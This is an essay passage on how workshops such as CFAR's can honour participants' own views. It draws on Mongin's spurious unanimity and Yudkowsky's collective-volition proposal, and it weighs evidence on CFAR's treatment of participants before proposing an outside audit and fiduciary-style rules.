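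The example is troubling even for people who doubt that we can add one person's gains to another's losses. Nadia wants the debate only if she thinks the chance of E is above two thirds, and Omar wants it only if he thinks the chance is below one third, so they could not both want it if they shared an estimate.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which would make life more convenient and leave the traditions they value intact. An international organization will pay for the bridge as soon as they all agree. Mongin thinks it should not treat their agreement as a reason to build, because it has only their reasons to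 go on and those reasons contradict each other. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a simpler case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

This is a particular problem for Salamon's phrase "initial epistemic vantage point". Judging by what a student believed when she arrived protects her from staff who want to substitute their own beliefs. But with Nadia and Omar, the staff would have to respect estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 for the same event. They would be arranging a debate that both people want, although nobody with one consistent opinion of the judge could think it good for both. If the staff instead decided that the chance was 0.5, they would calculate that each person should expect to lose 5 points, and would cancel the debate. They would then be overruling both people's beliefs with their own, which the standard was meant to prevent.

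A puzzle of Mongin's suggests a better approach. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. To give it numbers, suppose the urn holds 95 black balls and 5 white ones. An outsider asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even (0 or 2) or odd (1). Both drew white. Each sees a 95% chance that the other drew black, so each says the total is probably odd. The outsider can work out that neither would have said this without drawing white, so the total must be two, which is even.

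Both people reasoned well and agreed, but they were wrong. The outsider had no private information and could correct them just by hearing both answers. A group's initial vantage point could therefore mean either what each member knows separately or what they would all know if they pooled their information.

In Mongin's puzzle, the outsider only has to announce the two answers. Each person then realizes that the other drew a white ball, and both change their minds. Staff can do much the same for Nadia and Omar by telling each how confident the other is, and why, before asking again. This is a very short extrapolation, since anyone about to enter a contest would want to know that her opponents are equally sure of winning. If both still want the debate, the staff can hold it without claiming that the unanimous vote shows it will be good for everyone.

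Mongin considers counting unanimous preferences only when people also agree in their beliefs and values. But shared beliefs can mislead too, as in the urn example. He also applies his objection to people who agree about all the facts. In another version of the bridge example, everybody knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, because they fear that better-off people will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" feel the opposite. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin still thinks an observer shouldn't endorse the bridge just because they agree.

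Mongin's objection is much less persuasive here as a guide for institutions. Nobody is mistaken about what will happen, and everybody prefers the result overall. Mongin asks what would give an observer reason to think the bridge is good. Staff also need to know whether they have people's permission, which an informed person can give for reasons the others find absurd. Mongin himself distinguishes his target from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people, and he doubts that spurious unanimity discredits it.

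### Counting strength and clarity as well as numbers

Yudkowsky did not want his AI to settle disagreements by majority vote. In his example, a minor and self-contradictory preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The case for acting on a wish strengthens as more people share it, and as they feel more strongly about it or base it on a more settled philosophy. It weakens as more people oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less.

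Suppose 15 people in a group of 25 would quite like music while they work, and three can't concentrate with it on. The staff should probably leave it off, even though a majority would vote to turn it on.

Yudkowsky also thought it should take less agreement to block something than to bring it about. How much less depends on how specific the wish is. If some people ask the staff not to hold an event on the night before an exam, that rules out only one evening, so a few objections might be enough. A request for a particular speaker on Thursday at seven would need much wider support because it rules out nearly every other plan.

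These are sensible rules for a workshop, but they are hard to apply without Yudkowsky's imagined readout of everyone's brain. Once people know that strong wishes count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate, and a shy participant may lose to a dramatic one. The staff could give each person the same small number of objections to use during the week, so anyone who used one on the music would have fewer left for things that matter more to her. This would still be unfair to someone who has many serious objections.

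It can also be unclear which side is objecting. If the music is already playing, the three people who want silence are asking for a change, and the other 15 can say that they are the ones objecting to it. The rule then favors whatever arrangement the staff started with. Staff can avoid this by comparing how each arrangement affects people. Music keeps three people from working, while silence only makes the session a little duller for the others.

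Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused designing a procedure for asking humanity what arrangements it wants with describing arrangements that would be pleasant to live under. He demoted these rules to the second task and called them "auxiliary dynamics". He worried that humanity might find them too hard to replace if they were part of the original procedure. Similarly, a club that requires unanimity for every decision, including changes to that requirement, could not drop it while one member wanted to keep a veto.

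That worry is much smaller for an institution that can change the rules at its next workshop. A workshop is also more like a week-long arrangement than a procedure for redesigning the future of the species. Staff can reasonably borrow the rules for a workshop but can't claim that Yudkowsky considered them a settled theory of fairness.

### What a majority could do to a minority

Even well-informed people may agree to harm others. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of humanity cares about fairness, and that extrapolation doesn't change the rest. The 80% might pass a rule allowing anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them, because the rule wouldn't hurt the 80%. They might also vote to take away the influence of the other 20%. He admits that under his proposal "this is a real possibility".

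One of his readers, Christian Rovner, found this very uncomfortable and wanted the procedure to rule it out. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. If the programmers wrote their own list of rights into the AI, they would be imposing their morality on everyone, and they would want to stop programmers with a different morality from doing the same. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten himself.

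His other argument for a collective procedure is that humanity could later use it to give each person control over her own life. If the programmers gave everyone separate control from the start, nobody would have the power to change how those separate wishes interact, so any mistake in the design would be permanent. He thought humanity would probably adopt a bill of rights for itself. As a safeguard, he suggested that a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or stop everything, without being able to edit it.

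These replies are stronger for an AI that will shape the whole future than for an institution. Workshop staff might promise that nobody will have to discuss her childhood in front of the group. If three of their ten promises turn out to be silly, they can change them before the next workshop. For an institution, the argument about undoing mistakes actually supports such promises. Participants who start with control over what they disclose can later agree to share more, but someone whom the majority has pressed into telling a secret can't make the others forget it. An institution should therefore start with individual protections and let people give them up for themselves.

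Yudkowsky is right, though, that individual control can't settle everything, because somebody still has to decide who counts as an individual and what happens when people's choices affect one another. He points out that the extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old baby, taken alone, might not include growing into an ordinary adult. In a workshop, the room temperature affects everyone, so the staff can't give each person a veto over it. They should keep individual protections for what happens to a particular person, such as being touched, questioned or criticized, and look for a fair way to make decisions that affect everyone.

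A reader also suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare person's vision might be better than the majority's. Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving wiser people more weight, partly because someone would first have to define wisdom. Staff can likewise listen to a good argument from anyone without giving that person more weight.

An institution could benefit from its own version of the Last Judge, an outsider who can stop a practice but can't redesign the program. She would have less room to impose her own tastes than a new director would, and she wouldn't depend on the majority's approval.

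### Ways to live with the disagreement

*Talking first* takes little effort and often helps, even if nobody ends up agreeing. List and Pettit describe a pattern of opinion that prevents contradictions like the one about the career exercise. In this pattern, the staff could line up all 25 people so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. The majority's answers then match those of the 13th person in line, whose views are consistent. The career exercise doesn't fit this pattern because the nine people who support it stand in the middle, with opponents on both sides. After discussion, the participants might find that they differ in only one way, such as how cautious they are. Deliberative polls aim for this kind of well-informed discussion. But people may also give in to group pressure, and the staff could mistake this for a real change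 of mind.

*Separate tracks* solve the problem of the free day most directly, with ten people attending lectures, eight practicing in pairs and seven holding a discussion. But if one instructor has six hours to teach, he can spend only two with each track. People also lose the chance to hear from those who wanted something else, which may have been one of their reasons for coming. And some choices, such as the volume in a shared room, have to be the same for everyone.

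*Opt-outs* work well for the career exercise. The nine supporters can criticize one another's plans while the other 16 do something different. The alternative has to be worth doing, because people are hardly free to decline if their only other option is an hour alone in a corridor. Leaving may also reveal something about the people who leave. Staff can reduce this problem by asking everyone to choose privately in advance, which also avoids relying on a default. Opt-outs don't help when an activity needs everybody, or when a person objects to what the others will do or say about her in her absence.

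*Vetoes* protect everyone completely from the group's plans, but a group that uses them for everything may do very little. Suppose each of the 25 people independently has a 5% chance of objecting to any session. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the group would hold only three or four of twelve planned sessions. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only when its members largely agree will usually be in "suspended animation". A veto also gives great power to anyone who doesn't mind if nothing happens. It makes more sense to let each person veto what the staff do to her than to let her cancel the program for everyone.

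*Agreeing only on a procedure* lets people accept results they dislike. The group could draw lots in proportion to people's first choices, with a 40% chance of lectures, 32% of practice and 28% of discussion, or take turns if it has several free days. It could also appoint one person to decide when the votes go in a circle, with a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare this arrangement to the authority of a company's directors. All of these are fairer than letting an instructor quietly arrange the votes, though a lottery may choose the option that causes the most unhappiness.

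The group has to choose the procedure before anyone knows how people will vote. Otherwise, those who want discussion will insist on comparing lectures and practice first, and the group will end up arguing about the agenda instead of the free day. Groups can also disagree about which questions to treat as reasons and which as conclusions. Yudkowsky uses "gerrymandering" to mean searching through acceptable procedures for one that suits the person choosing. Even a unanimous choice of procedure can be spurious, because two camps may both accept a vote that each expects to win. The staff can ask people whether they would still accept the vote if they lost.

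*Selecting people who already agree* is the easiest way to remove the disagreement. If the staff admit only the ten people who rank lectures first, practice second and discussion third, they can give everyone they admit exactly what they want. They will appear to meet the standard perfectly, but only because they have changed whom it covers. They haven't treated the other 15 people any better, and they have failed Salamon's condition that people of *varied* initial views should want to take part.

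An institution can select the people it serves without deceiving anyone. A school for beginners can turn away experts, and a course accurately described as a week of lectures will attract people who like lectures, but they are deciding for themselves. Staff shouldn't, however, advertise a course for everyone and then screen out applicants who might object to how they run it. They should say openly whom they are excluding and why.

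### People outside the room

All 25 participants might sincerely want to sing on the lawn until two every morning. If the staff allowed it, they could honor every participant's initial values and avoid all spurious agreement, but the singing could still keep the neighbors awake. The participants can consent only to their own loss of sleep, not the neighbors'.

Mongin's bridge example raises a problem about outsiders that he doesn't discuss. The international organization waits for the people on one side of the river to agree, but the bridge also ends in the neighboring country, whose people might have their own views about it. He does mention that a bridge would redirect trade in ways its supporters may not have considered, which could put a ferry operator on either bank out of work.

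An institution can't promise outsiders everything it promises participants. It doesn't know most of them, and it has no duty to run a program that suits them. The people who sing on the lawn still owe the neighbors the duties everyone owes, such as not injuring or deceiving them, and the group can't vote to suspend these. Where a practice would seriously burden particular outsiders, the staff should ask them about it, or at least consider how they would want to be treated if they knew the plan. With a week's notice, the neighbors might accept one late night but not five.

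Staff should weigh an outsider's objection by what a practice does to him, not by how much it annoys him to know about it. A neighbor kept awake by the program has a claim on the staff, but one who dislikes the thought of people learning to debate has almost none, because the class does nothing to him. If annoyance counted, the most disapproving people in town would have the most influence over the program.

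Some of the people affected, such as young children and people not yet born, can't answer. Yudkowsky would have started with the humans now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He had to start with some group, because a group can't vote on its membership until someone has decided who may vote. But that first decision favors whoever is already included. An institution has the same problem when it asks its current participants about a change that will mostly affect future ones. It can reduce the bias by also asking former participants and people who are thinking of applying, and by appointing someone to speak for those who can't yet take part.

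## Judging whether an institution has met the standard

An institution could adopt all the rules so far and still apply them badly, so somebody has to check what happens to the people it serves. CFAR is a good case because it set the standard for itself, and because one of its founders and a former employee have argued in public about how it treated people. Salamon reports in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) that it ran about sixty multi-day events from 2012 to 2020, with close to two thousand participants. She explains in *What’s going on at CFAR?* (2025) that the number of individuals is somewhat lower because some people came more than once.

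Nobody seems to have independently measured whether CFAR treated these people as they would have wished. The evidence is CFAR's own surveys and what staff and participants have written.

### What CFAR chose to measure

For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) surveyed people about a week before they attended a CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their satisfaction with work had risen by 0.36 standard deviations, and their self-reported effectiveness at planning and finishing projects had risen by 0.45. Their incomes, working hours and satisfaction with their friendships had not changed significantly.

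Keys, who worked for CFAR, had no comparison group, so some participants might have improved without the workshop. He offers some evidence against this. Happiness doesn't usually rise during people's twenties, for example, and participants who waited longer before the second survey had not improved more. He also admits that the workshop may have taught people which answers sound good.

Even if the workshops caused every improvement, the survey would show only that participants benefited. It couldn't show that staff treated them as they wished, because none of its outcome measures concerned treatment. The averages could also hide a minority who did badly. Suppose 95% of participants improve by 0.6 standard deviations and 5% get worse by 1 standard deviation. The average change is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.52, very close to the 0.54 that Keys found when he combined the measures that had improved.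 Any participants who got worse might also be among the 61 who never answered the second survey.

CFAR later moved away from the 2015 questions, and a commenter on *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* asked why. In its 2017 impact report, CFAR counted alumni who had an "increase in expected impact" (CFAR, 2017). To count someone, staff had to judge that the person was on a high-impact path, that this path was substantially better than the old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Donors could qualify by giving $5,000 to effective charities. By June 2017, six months after Salamon stated the standard, 159 of 894 alumni had met all three criteria.

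This was a reasonable way to study CFAR's effect on the world, but it measures people's lives by CFAR's values rather than the values they arrived with. Someone who came for help choosing a career, got excellent help and became a contented music teacher would probably not count as a success, while someone whom the staff had steered into AI safety against her original wishes would.

The report contains some evidence that this wasn't what usually happened. CFAR profiled 22 alumni, 12 of whom were working directly on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before they came, and it was already a major focus for 8 of them. But CFAR chose these 22 because of where they had ended up, so little can be learned from them about the other 872. CFAR also acknowledged that its method would tend to miss people whom it had diverted from better work. In 2025, one former participant wrote that a workshop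 ten years earlier had prompted them to start studying how to help make AI more powerful. They now think it was bad that the workshop had this effect.

### The dispute of autumn 2025

CFAR had largely stopped running workshops when Salamon announced in autumn 2025 that it would try again. Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, commented on her announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going.

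Sabien wrote that he had directly observed staff members who did not reliably have participants' best interests at heart. He said they had agendas, often unstated, that could push a participant's interests down to second or third place or lower. He added that for more than 95% of participants this didn't seem to be a problem, but he worried that staff might find some interesting use for the rest and try to maneuver them. He expected the problem to continue because some of the same people were involved.

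Salamon disagreed. She wrote that she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she had an agenda relevant to a particular participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she generally told that person. In her view, she and other staff had followed the basic rules of decent treatment throughout. (She was answering an earlier version of Sabien's comment, which he says made the same core claim.)

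She did acknowledge hurting people in other ways, by trying to talk with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure, though most of these people weren't participants in the main workshops. Many past participants had told CFAR, some of them years later, that they were glad they came, but she suspected that a number had suffered "subtle damage" to their skills, outlook or tastes that neither they nor the staff could easily track. She expected some of this to happen again and hoped to make it rarer.

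Another commenter, Tsvi, thought that CFAR had often helped people, himself included, but had also fairly often damaged how they thought. He said it had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as "authors of the group narrative", meaning people who help decide what the group believes about itself and its purpose. This complaint differs from Sabien's because an instructor with no hidden agenda could still give students the impression that the important questions were already settled.

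A former staff member at a related program defended it. These workshops recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded, and stated this on their website. About a quarter of the content was Circling, a practice in which a group talks about what people are feeling in the moment. Staff sometimes spent days having deeply personal conversations with participants, then decided fairly quickly in a meeting that some of them had not made the cut. The commenter wrote that this could feel callous, but knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or treated badly. The program had disclosed its recruiting aim, as the disclosure test requires. An outsider would still want to know whether participants realized that the person comforting them would later help decide whether they made the cut.

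### What outsiders can conclude

Sabien's claim is hard to check because he gave no examples. One reader urged him to describe particular incidents so that others could judge them and CFAR could respond. Sabien answered that he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he didn't have. He may well have good reasons, such as other people's privacy, but without examples readers can only weigh his reputation against Salamon's.

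Salamon's denial can't settle the question either. She knows her own intentions better than anyone else, but she agreed that people's judgments of their own intentions are not reliable. The word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions, and she can't have seen everything her colleagues did.

Reports from happy participants don't refute Sabien. If 5% of participants had the kind of experience he describes, someone who asked ten randomly chosen alumni would have about a 60% chance of finding none of them (0.95¹⁰), and would need to ask 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures also assume that the people affected know about it, which they may not if the damage was subtle or the agenda stayed hidden. But finding only happy participants doesn't support Sabien either, since that would also happen if the true figure were zero.

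Outsiders can be more confident about what Salamon concedes in *What's going on at CFAR?*, because it is a fundraising appeal and she had some reason to leave these things out. She writes that she was frightened about AI risk all the time and went to workshops partly to make progress on it. She judged which participants most deserved attention mainly by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate, or help organize and spread the community, and she was too tired to take much interest in anything else they could do. She also says that staff sometimes tried to do something "to" their guests.

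None of this shows that staff deceived anyone. But a student who came for help with her own life would hardly have wanted instructors to give her less attention because she was no use to their cause, so on Salamon's own account CFAR sometimes fell short of its promise to *each* student. Salamon also writes that when CFAR was criticized in public, she used to think she had to change what it was doing, refute the critic, or arrange things so that such people wouldn't object next time, for instance by withholding information about how CFAR worked. The last option fails the disclosure test.

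CFAR's funding made the problem harder. Most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help reduce the risk in other ways. An instructor who ignored a student's potential as a recruit was therefore ignoring what most donors were paying for.

### The restarted workshops

CFAR held its new workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Each was planned to last four and a half days, with about 25 participants. Several practices that Salamon announced beforehand serve particular parts of the standard.

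Salamon published a list of people who probably shouldn't come, including people who don't want so much company, people in the middle of a project they don't want to leave, and anyone with a history of mania or psychosis. The list is useful from an applicant's initial vantage point, since it tells them something they would want to know before they pay. Salamon knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after past events, among about 1,800 people. She also knew of one person who had an episode after being accepted but before attending. That case suggests that some episodes would have happened anyway, but she doesn't say how many people were waiting or for how long, so readers can't compare the rate among people waiting with the rate among attendees.

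The list also warns off people who hate being told how to think by others who don't understand them. This is admirably frank, but it may keep away those who would notice if instructors were overbearing. CFAR could then get more favorable feedback without treating anyone better. Salamon's standard requires people with varied initial views, so an outsider should look at who stayed away because of the warning.

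Participants can also ask for a refund two weeks after they get home if they don't think the experience was worth it. This serves the requirement that people should "stably on reflection" want to take part, because they decide after the excitement has faded. A refund returns the fee, normally between $2,000 and $5,000, but it can't undo a change in someone's outlook. Participants who ask for one also judge the workshop by whatever values it left them with. Two weeks may be too short for subtle damage to appear.

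The third practice is a *plurality of frameworks*. Salamon wanted the workshops to feel like a convention of hobbyists from many philosophical schools, who could bring and teach their own ideas. This helps keep the promise to let students develop toward whichever side their own thoughts and values lead, and it partly answers Tsvi. But the staff still choose most of the classes. One reader of her year-end post noticed this tension and suggested telling participants which parts are meant to teach something and which parts the group can steer.

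Salamon has also changed what she asks donors to pay for. CFAR no longer presents itself as a way to recruit for AI safety, and if it can't survive without presenting itself that way, she plans to close it. This may matter more than the other changes because it removes a reason to break the promise. She didn't yet know whether the new approach would bring in enough money, and the November workshop lost about $28,400.

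Nearly all the evidence about how the workshops went comes from people who wanted them to succeed. CFAR reported that the November workshop "went quite well". Salamon felt relaxed around participants, and the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys. Another instructor, Jack Carroll, told her that he liked the participants for the first time and no longer felt at war with them, though he later said that "at war" was an exaggeration. This evidence is mostly about how the staff felt. Relaxed staff may well treat people better, but these staff may have been relaxed just because they had an easier group.

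A more useful sign is that participants rated an exercise called Questing above every other activity. In pairs, they took turns working on whatever they liked while their partner helped as directed. Similar exercises had left many earlier participants feeling hurried or attacked. In Questing, participants choose the task, so staff have less chance to substitute their own aims.

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* is an account by someone who flew from Australia to attend the workshop near Austin. The writer enjoyed it and saved at least 20 hours of work by discussing a research problem with instructors, but found the classes uneven, and some seemed heavy on theory or ideology. Some people cried during the small sharing groups, which the writer says depended heavily on the person and the group. Nothing in the account suggests that staff pressed anyone toward a cause, but one satisfied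 volunteer can't speak for all the participants.

### An audit that an outsider could run

Salamon asked readers of her announcement what data CFAR should collect. For judging the standard, the most important data come from before the workshop, and nobody can collect them afterwards. An audit could go like this:

1. **Record expectations.** Before participants arrive, the auditor asks each of them how they would want staff to behave in particular situations. If an instructor thinks you would be a good recruit, should she tell you at once? How hard may staff argue with you about your career?
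2. **Disclose aims.** The staff write down everything they hope to get from the workshop, including recruits, donations and material for research. Participants read this before they pay. Afterwards, the auditor asks them what they thought the staff wanted, because people often miss what they have been told.
3. **Find the missing people.** The auditor interviews those who declined a place, left early or asked for a refund.
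4. **Wait and ask again.** The auditor contacts everyone after three months and after a year, and asks about specific events as well as general satisfaction.
5. **Bring in someone without a stake.** A person who neither works for the institution nor belongs to its community reads all the answers and publishes the findings. The institution can reply but can't edit them.

Suppose a participant called Lena has answered the auditor's questions.

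| What Lena wrote beforehand | What happened | Did staff treat her as she wished? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me if you are considering me for a job." | An instructor assessed her for three days, then offered her one. | No, even if she took the job and loves it |
| "Argue with me as hard as you like." | An instructor criticized her plans for an hour and she was upset. | Yes, unless she asked him to stop |
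| Nothing about sharing feelings in a group | She felt unable to refuse. | Probably not, and the auditor should ask about this next time |

A satisfaction survey could easily get the first two rows the wrong way round. The third row shows that people can't list every wish in advance, so the auditor should add questions as earlier participants report things they hadn't expected.

Staff need to see some of these answers to follow them, so the auditor could show them half of the participants' answers and keep the rest sealed. If staff respect the wishes they have read but often go against the sealed ones, they can follow instructions but extrapolate poorly.

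This audit needs a control group less than Keys's survey did. A researcher checking whether a workshop made Lena happier has to know how happy she would have been without it, but an auditor checking whether an instructor hid his reasons for talking to her only has to know what he did and what she had asked for.

Lena may not notice every change in herself, so the auditor could also ask her friends. Keys had begun sending surveys to two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year after it. A friend might notice that Lena has become dismissive of people she used to respect.

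An audit of one workshop with 25 participants might easily miss a problem that affects one person in twenty. Four workshops would include five such people on average, so the auditor should continue for at least a year and report individual cases as well as averages. Former staff could also speak to her in confidence, and readers would learn far more from her findings than from another exchange of comments. If Sabien told her about incidents he can't describe in public, she could ask the other people involved and report whether she found a pattern, without naming anyone.

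### Fiduciaries and research ethics boards

People with power over others may be tempted to misuse it, so the law requires a *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, to put another person's interests ahead of their own. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits to the child, even though the child could not otherwise have had the lease.

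The court stopped the trustee from profiting without needing to decide whether he had meant well, and this removed the temptation for other trustees. A rule of this kind would suit a workshop, because Sabien and Salamon disagree largely about motives. Staff could promise that for six months they would not recruit participants or ask them for money, unless the participants had agreed to it before they came. An auditor could check whether staff had kept that promise without judging their motives.

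There is some evidence that such duties change behavior. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied variable annuities, a retirement product for which American brokers often earned more by selling worse versions. After the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard for retirement accounts, sales of high-expense annuities fell by about half. But brokers gain money, which is easy to trace and can be returned. A court could not make an instructor return what he gains by winning a student over to his cause.

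*Research ethics boards* review studies before they begin. In the United States, a board must have at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone who isn't a scientist. Members can't vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. Unlike an audit, a similar panel could require a workshop to drop a risky exercise before anyone had tried it.

How well these boards protect people is unclear. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that it had sent a fake proposal for a risky surgical product to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. In 2023 the office was still urging federal agencies to examine ways to measure whether boards protect the people in studies. Boards mostly read plans and consent forms, and a dishonest or careless researcher can write good ones.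 So an institution that gets a panel's approval still needs someone to ask participants what happened.

An auditor could use the investigators' trick and send a volunteer to a workshop as an ordinary participant with strong doubts about the staff's cause. This would pass the disclosure test if staff knew that it might happen at any workshop but not when. The other participants would also need to know that it might happen, since they may say private things in front of the volunteer. The volunteer should report only on the staff.
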